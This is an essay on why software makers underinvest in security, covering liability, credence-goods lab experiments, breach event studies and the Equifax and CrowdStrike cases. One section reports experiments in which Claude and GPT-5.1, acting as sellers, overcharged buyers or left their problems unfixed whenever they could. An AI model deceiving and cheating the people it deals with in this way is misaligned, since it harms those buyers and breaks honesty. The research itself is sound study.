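After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Odlyzko pointed out in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security* that insecure computers had not brought down a single bank, and that poor information security had played no part in the massive financial disasters of those years. He makes the same case in a 2019 essay, whose abstract appears with a recommendation from the security expert Bruce Schneier in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*. Odlyzko argues that society muddled through by adapting methods that already worked in the physical world. He calls this approach "chewing gum and baling wire" and expects it to continue.

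Security also takes time and makes systems less convenient to use. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that users who ignore security advice are often sensible, because following it would take more of their time than it is worth. If a company makes 1,000 employees spend two extra minutes a day logging in, at $30 an hour over 250 working days, that costs $250,000 a year. If the new login prevents $150,000 of expected losses a year, the company was better off with the weaker one. Odlyzko claims in *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure* that people can't build secure systems and couldn't live with them if they could.

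This is a serious challenge to the objection from software. If companies fixed what was worth fixing and left the rest, software is not an example of failed self-correction, and one might expect the makers of AI agents to do equally well. However, insecurity may be manageable and still cost too much. The firm in the table above could keep spending $100,000 for decades without causing a disaster, and everyone together would still lose $200,000 more than necessary each time.

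Anderson's account implies that vendors would fix many more flaws if a law made them liable for the losses, while Odlyzko's implies that they would mostly pay the claims and change little. The evidence from cash machines supports Anderson's account, but it is only one case.

A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years, so the absence of disasters is weaker evidence than it seems. Odlyzko's record is good evidence that everyday insecurity is survivable, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large the rarest losses could be.

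### Losses larger than the company

A vendor that is legally liable for all the harm it causes may still be unable to pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms that cannot fully pay the damages a court orders. Such a firm has too little reason to be careful, because it can lose no more than it owns.

Suppose a company has $500 million in assets, and its software has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $500 million, so its own expected cost is only $500,000 a year. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would spare the public $25 million a year on average but save the company only $250,000 a year, so the company won't buy it.

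The company would also gain nothing from making the disaster smaller. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion would greatly benefit everyone else, but the company would go bankrupt either way. Shavell (2005) adds that such parties not only take too little care but also engage in the dangerous activity too often. A possible remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, which could keep this company out of the business altogether.

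This is the bankruptcy problem that Narayanan and Kapoor conceded. The other explanations have implications for rare, very large losses too.

| Explanation | What to expect for rare, very large losses |
|---|---|
| Buyers cannot tell | Makers underspend badly, since years of ordinary use won't reveal whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million |
| Harm to outsiders | The maker's share of the harm shrinks as a disaster spreads beyond its customers |
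| Sell first, fix later | Makers count on a patch, which comes too late if the first failure is irreversible |
| A firm's own spending | Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes, but expect a firm that fears ruin to spend more than their model recommends |
| Judgment-proof problem | The maker's reason to spend stops growing once the loss exceeds its assets |
| Tolerable insecurity | Firms mostly ignore such losses; by AcaWiki's *Cybersecurity is not very important*, a summary of Odlyzko's essay, general resilience helps most |

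In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm spends more on security as the possible loss grows, while in Shavell's, spending stops rising past a certain point. Which model is more realistic probably depends on who controls the firm. A founder with everything invested in it may fear its collapse enough to spend heavily on preventing it, while an investor who owns shares in fifty companies can afford to lose one.

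None of the explanations gives much support to step 4 of the self-correction argument, the claim that fixing small failures also prevents catastrophic ones. Under several of them, a company could fix every failure its customers notice and still spend almost nothing on preventing a failure that would destroy it.

### A model of spending on AI safety

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking takes human attention, which is scarce. As the gap widens, it becomes rational for a company to use agents whose work nobody has checked. The company keeps the gains and, as in Anderson's argument about outsiders, much of the risk falls on everyone else.

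*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety spending in more detail. One provider sells access to a language model, and two or more competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. In the basic version, only the firms lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen.

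Each firm chooses its own amount of safety training, k, to make this total as small as possible:

A × b / (k + n^ρ)^β + λ × k

The first term is the firm's cost from accidents, and the second is its spending on training, at a price of λ per unit. The amount of training the provider does is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's training because general training suits a travel agency less well than training on the agency's own data. The number b measures how much avoidable accidents cost before extra training, and β measures how quickly training reduces those accidents. The number A measures how strongly the firm's profits respond to its costs. When β is 1, the accident term has the same form as the example from Gordon and Loeb.

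Suppose β and λ are both 1 and A × b is 400. The total is then smallest when the provider's and the firm's contributions add up to 20. If the provider contributes 5, the firm adds 15. If the provider raises its contribution to 12, the firm cuts its own to 8 and the product is no safer. The provider's contribution makes the product safer only if it exceeds 20.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, apparently because each gains partly at its rivals' expense. This partly supports the idea that markets reward safety. But competition also reduces profits, which can make the firms less willing to invest. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every firm but it receives only part of the gain through bargaining. The firms would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate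 with it separately and don't reach that deal.

Making the provider liable for accidents that training can prevent raises safety spending, because it makes training more valuable. Liability for accidents that training can't prevent lowers safety spending, because it makes the product more expensive, so firms sell less and each safety improvement saves less money. In the economic model, safety spending rises and falls with the profit margin available with a perfectly trained AI model, multiplied by the cost of preventable accidents.

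Suppose the margin is 50 cents and preventable accidents cost 1 cent per sale. Multiplied together, these give 50. A law that adds half a cent of preventable cost and 2 cents of unpreventable cost changes the result to 48 × 1.5, or 72, and safety spending rises. A law that adds 0.2 cents of preventable cost and 20 cents of unpreventable cost changes it to 30 × 1.2, or 36, and spending falls. A court that held providers responsible even for bad outcomes they could not have avoided might therefore get less safety than one that held them responsible only for those that training could have prevented.

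In Tsoy's model, a law that moves existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider charges the firms for the risk it has taken on. This happens because both sides understand the risk and negotiate over it. Bank customers in Britain could hardly negotiate the rules on disputed cash machine withdrawals, so it mattered a great deal who had to pay. Moving liability should matter most between parties who never bargain, such as a software maker and the guests whose details its customer lost.

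Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training predictably reduces. The model also assumes that accidents cost the firms something, which is step 2 of the self-correction argument. If customers never noticed the chatbot's bad advice and no regulator penalised it, the travel agency's b would be close to zero, and under the formula it would spend nothing on safety.

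## Laboratory markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Whether customers notice poor quality depends partly on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs, which a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part on the bill.

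Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence goods" in two ways. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether the problem has gone away, as with car repairs. In the second, they know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food. Software security mostly resembles the second kind. A hotel knows it wants a booking system that doesn't leak data, but five years without a known breach could mean that the system is secure, that nobody attacked it, or that nobody noticed a leak.

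A company that hires a specialist to look after its security also has the problem a car owner has with a mechanic. The provider knows more about the risks than its clients do, so it can gain by misreporting them. In *Information Security as a Credence Good*, Ke, Hui and Yue (2013) find that letting clients get a second opinion may not stop this when the provider has connected its clients' systems to one another.

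### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck and colleagues built a credence goods market in a laboratory, with 936 undergraduates who earned about 14 euros on average. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a 50% chance of a serious problem, which only an expensive treatment would fix. Otherwise the problem was minor, and a cheap treatment would also fix it. Only sellers learned which problem a buyer had.

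A fix was worth 10 points to the buyer. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before buyers decided whether to trade, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points for the round.

Suppose a seller posts prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, the most common pair in the basic version of the game, and a buyer with a serious problem accepts. An honest seller spends 6 to provide the expensive treatment and charges 8, so both sides gain 2. A dishonest seller provides the cheap treatment but charges 8, so the seller gains 6 and the buyer loses 8 and still has the problem. If the problem is minor, both sides gain 4 when the seller is honest. A dishonest seller still provides the cheap treatment and charges 8, but the treatment fixes the problem, so the buyer can't tell that they were overcharged.

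The buyer gains 3 points on average from an honest seller but loses 3 to one who always cheats. Not buying earns the buyer 1.6 points, which is better than dealing with a cheat. Standard theory therefore predicts no trade at all, a more extreme version of what happens to good cars in Akerlof's model.

Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of four possible changes to the market:

- Under liability, a seller had to fix the problem but could still overcharge.
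- Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the price of that treatment. The seller could still choose the wrong one.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but they didn't learn how those sellers had treated anyone else.
- With competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them. Without it, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

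In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 for one treatment and 10 for the other earns 4 from either, so the seller has no reason to provide the wrong one, and buyers should realise this.

The table gives the results for 8 of the 16 combinations. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, after subtracting what they could have had without trading.

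| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Serious problems that sellers left unfixed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | None | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | None | 92% |

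Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability on its own achieved nothing, because hardly any sellers chose prices that removed the temptation to cheat. At prices of 6 and 8, for example, the cheap treatment earns a seller 4 and the expensive one only 2. Competition cut the average price from about 7.1 to 5.4 and drew in more buyers, but it didn't make sellers treat them any better. (The rise in unfixed problems from 53% to 73% was not statistically significant.)

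Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% of the cases where it was possible to 62%, and more buyers traded. But sellers left about as many serious problems unfixed as before, so the extra trust mostly benefited the sellers. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even have made buyers too trusting. Reputation coincided with a clear improvement only when combined with verifiability and competition, and even then efficiency was little more than half of what liability achieved alone.

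Buyers without any protection earned an average of 1 point a round, less than if they had never traded. In the markets without liability, competition or reputation, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful fix, compared with 32% after an unfixed problem. But buyers learned slowly, because those who happened to have minor problems could deal with cheats for several rounds without finding out. Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, which helps explain why the market didn't collapse.

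The experiment's design partly guaranteed that liability would succeed, because the computer didn't let a liable seller leave a problem unfixed. Nobody had to sue, and no seller could write a disclaimer or go bankrupt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much a real liability law would achieve. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is hard to impose when a court can't verify the outcome, or when the outcome also depends on the customer's behaviour. Software has both problems, and the second arises, for example, when a customer may have failed to install a patch.

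The results for competition and reputation are more relevant to the self-correction argument, which relies on customers leaving bad sellers for better ones. Buyers in the laboratory could switch sellers at no cost, but sellers still left most of the serious problems unfixed.

When liability was combined with competition, sellers cut their prices so far that they earned about 1.2 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out. In a real market, some of them would presumably leave or raise their prices.

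### Later evidence from people

If every buyer has a serious problem, the same game becomes a market for experience goods, because anyone who gets the cheap treatment finds out immediately that it didn't work. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran ran essentially that version in 2007 and 2008, and found that both reputation and competition greatly improved sellers' behaviour. Dulleck and colleagues think reputation did less in their market because cheating could stay hidden. These were separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that market forces that work well when buyers see the failure can work poorly when it is hidden.

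In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) repeated the credence goods game online with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers in the United States. They played a single round under each rule, always with competition. About 80% of buyers traded under liability, compared with about 65% under verifiability and about 65% with no rule. This agrees with the 2011 results.

However, only 15% to 20% of Erlei's sellers chose to overcharge, whereas the students in 2011 overcharged 79% of the time under competition. Erlei's sellers were a different population and had no further rounds in which to learn how profitable cheating was. The amount of cheating in such experiments evidently depends a lot on who is playing and for how long, so the ranking of the rules is more useful than any single percentage.

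Real repair markets have similar problems. Dulleck and colleagues cite a field study by Henry Schneider, who found that American garages made unnecessary repairs, neglected urgent defects and billed for work they had not done. Erlei summarises a later field experiment on repairs in which Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter found that customers did no better when they could diagnose the fault themselves, but that online ratings helped.

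Ratings combine the experience of many customers, while the laboratory buyers knew only their own. This may explain why the ratings result seems to contradict the weak effect of reputation in 2011. Combined experience should help buyers avoid software that crashes, but it helps much less with a hidden flaw, because even a large number of hotels will rate a booking system highly if none of them has noticed a leak.

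### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei also ran the market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in every role. Claude buyers never traded in simulations without liability and always traded when there was liability. Their refusal to trade without it was reasonable, because Claude sellers cheated whenever they could when told to maximise their own profit, and mostly did so when given no goal.

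With no rules in place, human buyers were also wary of Claude. While 66% traded with human sellers, 44% to 50% traded with profit-maximising Claude sellers, depending on the data the model had received. Under liability, about 78% traded whether the seller was human or Claude.

The second study, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one-round markets without safeguards, GPT buyers stayed out of the market unless the sellers' goal was to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. In 16-round markets, sellers lowered their prices and most buyers entered. The table compares these longer markets with the students' results from 2011, under competition only.

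| Players | Buyers who traded | Serious problems that sellers left, or intended to leave, unfixed | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2011 | 73% | 73% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | Nearly 100% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own profit | 67% | 100% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, be fair to the buyer | 100% | 2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise combined payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.4 |

GPT buyers chose mainly on price and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. Even when buyers could recognise individual sellers, sellers with no stated goal left 87% of serious problems unfixed. Trade was also more concentrated than in the student markets. A GPT seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, while a student seller had one or two.

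Erlei and Meub report an efficiency of 47% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal and 13% for the students, but most of that gap comes from differences in how the two figures were calculated. A buyer and a seller together earned about 3.7 points a round in the GPT market and about 3.6 in the student market. Student sellers could collect 1.6 points by not trading, and the formula for the students' efficiency subtracts this amount.

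These percentages are not a forecast of how newer models will behave, because both models are old and a one-sentence instruction cut cheating from 100% to almost nothing. Honest sellers maximising the combined payoff also lost about 0.8 points a round, which a business could not sustain. But competition among GPT sellers, much as among students, lowered prices without making the selfish ones more honest. If companies let AI agents buy for them and those agents choose mainly on price, sellers will have even less reason to spend money on quality that buyers can't see.

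### Expert buyers and outside testers

Large, expert customers probably face less difficulty than laboratory experiments suggest. A bank can hire engineers to examine a product before it signs, demand security terms in a multiyear contract, and threaten to take a lot of money elsewhere. Knowledge seems to protect buyers. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

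Expert customers may also protect other customers. Sellers in the laboratory knew which buyers had serious problems and could choose to cheat only them. A software maker usually sells the same program to everyone and doesn't know whom attackers will choose, so when it fixes a flaw for a demanding bank, it also fixes it for a small hotel, provided both use the same product.

Other simplifications make the laboratory results too optimistic. Students with an unfixed problem found out at the end of the round, while the victim of a breach may not find out for months. All the harm fell on the buyer and none on outsiders such as the hotel's guests. A buyer also couldn't lose more than 11 points in a round, so the experiments provide no evidence about rare, enormous losses.

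The laboratory markets also had no outside testers. A reliable security label would make security more like a search good, whose quality buyers can check before they buy. One part of Erlei's study comes close to testing such a label. Human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, and some buyers could see which goal each seller had chosen.

When buyers could not see the sellers' goals and no other rule applied, 53% chose a Claude seller that maximised its own profit, and 20% chose one that maximised the combined payoff. When buyers could see the goals, the shares were 11% and 58%, even though the profit-maximising seller charged at most 5 points and the other charged up to 8. So people will pay more for quality they can't observe if they believe the label stating the seller's goal. Erlei's buyers could trust the label because the experimenters guaranteed that it was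 true and that the model would act on it.

A real label has to earn that trust, and the US government's label is not yet on any products. The government announced the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected household devices, in July 2023, and its rules took effect in August 2024. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) describes what followed. The testing company UL, which was to lead the work, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had raised concerns about its ties to China. The FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026 and now aims to have labels on products in 2027.

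Much of the Cyber Trust Mark scheme is still undecided, including the security requirements and how laboratories will test for them. Manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years under a proposal open for comment until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Without renewal, a device that passed its test in 2027 could still carry the label in later years despite well-known flaws, which could appear by 2029. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home security cameras. A code on the label would link shoppers to details such as how long the manufacturer promises security support.

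The FCC has not shielded participants from lawsuits, so a manufacturer whose labelled camera gets hacked may have to defend its security claims in court. This risk makes the label more believable but also gives manufacturers a reason not to apply for it. The scheme will have several administrators, and if manufacturers can choose among them, they may look for the most lenient, as Anderson found with the Common Criteria.

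Even a successful Cyber Trust Mark would cover only a small part of the problem. It excludes products meant mainly for businesses, including most of the network equipment and office software that attackers use to reach large organisations.

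## How share prices and customers react to breaches

Even where buyers can't judge security in advance, a company that neglects it might lose customers and investors after a breach. Step 2 of the self-correction argument, that the cost of a failure reaches the company responsible, depends partly on whether this happens. Most of the evidence comes from share prices, because they are public and companies rarely let researchers see what each customer buys.

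### How an event study works

An event study estimates the effect of news on a company by comparing its share return with the return expected without the news. Suppose a retailer announces a breach and its share falls 2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market, it would have fallen 1.2% anyway. The other 0.8% is the abnormal return, written as −0.8%. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, give the general formula:

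abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return and M is the market's. Here β is 1.2, and α, the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, is assumed to be zero. Ford and colleagues estimated α and β from the 120 trading days before each announcement. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over several days, often from the day before the announcement to the day after, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react.

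Share prices move for many reasons, so a fall of 0.8% after any one attack could easily be chance. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 reports of attacks on US companies. The three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, far larger than a 0.8% fall. Averaging all 776 reduces the margin of error enough that the mean of −0.30% is statistically significant, but only just.

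### What investors expect a breach to cost

Share prices seem to fall when companies report breaches. A meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 announcements, found a statistically significant fall overall. The fall varied with the breach's type and date, the country, and the company's size. Many of the studies probably include the same famous American breaches, so the total overstates how much evidence there is.

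Researchers disagree more about the size of the fall. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, 2021) found substantial losses after attacks that exposed personal financial information. Richardson, Smith and Watson (*Much Ado about Nothing*, 2019), who summarised their findings for the LSE, found very small losses. The table also includes a sample of newswire reports from Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues (*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*) and a sample of American health care breaches from *Regulation of data breach publication*.

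| Study | Sample | Average abnormal return around the news |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 US attacks, 2005 to 2017 | −0.84% |
| Richardson, Smith and Watson | 827 US breaches at 417 companies | A loss of under 0.3%, gone within days |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Newswire reports, 2012 to 2022 | −0.89%, not significant after corrections |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 US reports, 2012 to 2022 | −0.30% |
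| Ford and colleagues | 44 European breaches, 2017 to 2019 | Slightly positive, not significant |
| *Regulation of data breach publication* | 185 US health care breaches | +0.20%, not significant |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each sample includes. US law requires health care providers to report breaches affecting more than 500 people, and over half of the breaches in the health care sample affected fewer than 4,000. Investors have little reason to care about a breach that small. Maréchal and colleagues, whose sample contains only incidents that made the news, found that health companies' shares fell by 5.2% on average. Kamiya and colleagues also found a clear difference by type of data. Shares fell by 1.09% at companies that lost financial information, such as card numbers, while the 0.23% fall at other companies could have been due to chance.

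The measured loss also depends on which companies are used for comparison. Richardson, Smith and Watson found a small effect, and Ford and colleagues suggest that this may be because the study compared each breached company with similar ones that had not been breached. Kamiya and colleagues found that shares in other companies in the same industry also fell, by 0.37% over the three days. If the matched companies' shares fell for the same reason, the comparison would hide part of the loss. Rivals' shares should have risen if investors had expected customers to switch to them, so investors seem to have expected higher costs or further attacks across the industry instead.

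Maréchal and colleagues object to the statistics in much of this literature. Attacks often hit similar companies and make share prices more volatile, so a standard test that treats each attack as independent exaggerates how certain the result is. After they corrected for this, the average loss of 0.89% in their sample was no longer statistically significant. Data breaches, as opposed to other incidents such as ransomware, still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%.

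A few extreme cases can also pull the averages down. The travel money company Travelex fell 75% over three days after an attack at the end of 2019, and later went into administration, which it blamed on both the attack and COVID-19. Ford and colleagues left it out of their average because COVID-19 might have affected share prices in the days after the attack. Including it would have lowered the average by about 1.7 percentage points. McGarry (2022), in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Share Prices*, found a significant average loss after breaches from 2007 to 2020, but a few extreme cases heavily influenced that average. The analysts and investors he interviewed regarded breaches as immaterial for a financially sound company and didn't expect customers to change their behaviour.

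### Repeat offenders and quiet announcements

Studies conflict on whether a second breach costs a company more than the first, as one would expect if investors punished negligence. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies reporting their first attack lost 0.79% over three days, while those attacked before lost 0.14%. They suggest that investors have already allowed for the risk at companies with a record of attacks, or that these companies have reassured them by reforming. Kamiya and colleagues, however, estimated that a company attacked again within a year lost about 2.5 percentage points more, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Investors may get used to attacks that are years apart but still be alarmed by two in quick succession.

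Press coverage also seems to matter. Attacks reported by prominent outlets cost companies 0.41%, compared with 0.05% for those reported only by local or minor ones. The gap is small relative to the margins of error, so it might be chance, or it might reflect the severity of the attacks, since prominent outlets presumably cover the worse ones. But if coverage does increase the loss, companies have a reason to announce breaches when journalists are busy with other news. If that tactic worked, the small loss measured in an event study could be mistaken for investor indifference. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) ask whether timing accounts for part of the market's reaction.

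News of a breach can also reach the market before it is announced. Michel, Oded and Shaked found in *Do security breaches matter?* that shares fell before the media reported a breach, probably because information had leaked, and rose afterwards, often by more than they had lost. Ford and colleagues cite evidence of insider trading before announcements. A study that starts measuring share prices on the day of the announcement would miss these early losses and might record only the recovery.

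Event studies also measure only how share prices respond to unexpected news. If investors already know that a company neglects security, its share price is already lower, and a breach that confirms their view will hardly move it. This could explain why Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-average data privacy scores lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others after a breach, controlling for size, profitability and several other differences. In principle, the market could reward good security all year round even though share prices fall only slightly after a breach. But investors would need to know which companies are secure, and even expert buyers find this hard to judge.

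### What customers do

In a survey by the security company Vercara, which Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite, 75% of American consumers said they would stop buying from a brand that suffered a cyber incident. Vercara sells protection against such incidents, and respondents could say they would leave without having to do it. But in surveys about breaches people had actually experienced, 77% of respondents were very satisfied with the company's response, and only about 11% of customers left.

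*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines actual purchases at Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from the company. They took 56 million card numbers over several months, apparently without the company noticing. The paper uses debit card transactions at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, roughly half before the news and half after.

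Hydari and colleagues compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that didn't. Comparing sales before and after the breach wouldn't have been enough, because people do less gardening and building as winter approaches. If angry customers were switching to Lowe's, sales at the first group of stores should have fallen relative to the second, but the researchers found no difference in sales or visits. The result was the same when they changed the distance to anywhere between one and six miles.

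This is good evidence against a mass boycott but weaker evidence against a modest one. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the margin of error allowed for a fall of about 16%. The figures for visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally, for instance by putting off a new kitchen. Home Depot didn't seem worried about sales. Its statement to investors that month mentioned the costs of liability, lawsuits and repairs, but no loss of customers.

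Customers may have had little reason to leave a breached retailer. US law puts the burden of proof in card disputes on the issuer, as it does with cash machines, so shoppers would bear few of the losses from fraud. The breach at Home Depot also didn't show that Lowe's was any safer. Hydari and colleagues argue that even customers who know about a breach will barely change their estimate of how likely another one is.

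Other studies have found that customers react more. Hydari and colleagues describe work by Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika on a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which was breached. Affected customers spent less through that channel, but many moved to another of the retailer's channels, and the effect faded. Regular customers reacted less than others. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Claire Lending, Kristina Minnick and Patrick Schorno, who found that deposits fell significantly at breached banks and sales fell at other breached companies. Kamiya and colleagues estimated that attacks involving financial information reduced annual sales growth by 3.2 percentage points, mostly at large companies and retailers, although this result was only marginally significant. Richardson, Smith and Watson, however, found no difference in revenue or sales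 growth between breached and matched companies.

The findings on banks are plausible, because depositors have a lot to lose and can often move their money within minutes. The evidence suggests that most customers of ordinary shops stay after a breach, and that some of those who leave come back. In both cases, customers punish breaches much less than they say they will.

### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, is the best-known case of a heavy penalty. On 7 September 2017 it announced that hackers had stolen personal data on about 143 million people. Its share price fell by roughly a third in just over a week, from about $143 to about $93. The 18.4% fall in the LSE summary reflects an earlier point in the slide. The chief executive lost his job and had to testify before Congress, and Equifax's credit rating was later downgraded. In 2019 the company agreed to pay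 between $575 million and $700 million to settle with regulators.

The settlement comes to about $4 to $5 per person affected. Equifax's shares took about two years to recover, but its revenue kept growing. Its main customers are lenders that buy credit reports. Most of the people whose data it lost had never chosen to deal with it and couldn't take their business elsewhere. Because they were third parties, most of the pressure on Equifax had to come from regulators and courts, and from investors who expected them to act.

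The hackers got into Equifax's systems through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites. Its volunteer developers had released a fix in March 2017, about two months before the theft began, but Equifax had failed to install it everywhere. Struts had no shareholders or paying customers who could penalize its developers for the flaw.

### The maker of the flawed software

The studies so far measure what happens to the company that was breached, but the objection from software is mainly about the company that wrote the flawed program, which is usually a different one. If a flaw in booking software exposes a hotel's guest list, newspapers will name the hotel, and its shares may fall while the software maker's don't move. Fear of a breach gives the hotel a reason to buy better software, but, as in the laboratory markets, it can do so only if it can tell which software is better.

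Event studies of software makers are therefore a closer test, but they are much rarer. Researchers collected reports of vulnerabilities from leading newspapers and from CERT, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and looked at the makers' share prices. On average, a maker lost about 0.6% of its value when somebody disclosed a flaw in one of its products. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $300 million, which would pay for a lot of testing.

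The 0.6% figure is weaker support for the self-correction argument than it looks, because it comes from the 2000s or earlier and from flaws prominent enough to be reported. It can't apply to every flaw today. Krebs on Security counted 1,093 in Microsoft's November 2026 release alone, and if each had cut the company's value by 0.6%, less than 1% of it would have been left. Even in 2008, routine disclosures had little effect. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports that a researcher at the security company McAfee found Microsoft's shares tended to be lower on the days it released its monthly fixes, but only slightly and briefly.

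The share price also falls when the public learns of a flaw, not when the maker ships it, so the penalty is for disclosure. A maker can avoid the loss by writing safer code, but it can also avoid it by looking less hard for flaws or fixing them without telling anyone, which is cheaper, at least until an attacker finds one.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, is a rarer case because the software maker took the blame and every customer saw the failure at once. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

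Investors reacted far more strongly than they do to a typical breach. The share price fell 11% that day, from about $343 to $305, and by early August it was down 36%, to about $218. Technology shares in general also fell in those weeks, so the abnormal return was smaller than the raw fall. By November 2024 the price was back above its pre-outage level.

Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after its outage. For the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported gross retention of 97%, meaning it kept 97% of the value of existing subscriptions. That was less than half a percentage point below the previous quarter. Keeping customers cost it something, because it had offered them extra products and more flexible terms after the outage. Large customers had also signed multi-year contracts and would have had to replace software on thousands of machines. High retention could therefore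 mean that customers forgave CrowdStrike or that they found it too much trouble to leave.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, said the outage had cost it more than $500 million, and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of Delta's claimed loss. To get around the cap, Delta alleged gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Passengers who missed weddings or operations had no contract with CrowdStrike.

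The CrowdStrike outage suggests that visibility alone is not enough to make investors and customers punish a software maker for long. It was clear what had failed and who had made it, and few software makers have had comparable publicity. One is SolarWinds, whose hacked update let Russian spies into US government networks in 2020. Yet within four months CrowdStrike had recovered its market value and kept nearly all its customers. It did change how it tests and releases updates, and it gave customers more control over when they receive them, which may have made a repeat less likely.

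### Whether the penalty changes spending

If a serious breach costs shareholders 0.84% of a company's value, the figure from Kamiya and colleagues, a $10 billion company would lose $84 million. With a 5% chance of such a breach each year, the average loss would be $4.2 million a year, and halving the risk would be worth up to $2.1 million a year to shareholders. If a breach costs 0.3%, halving the risk would be worth up to $750,000 a year. These sums could pay for training staff or installing patches faster, but not for rewriting a large body of old software.

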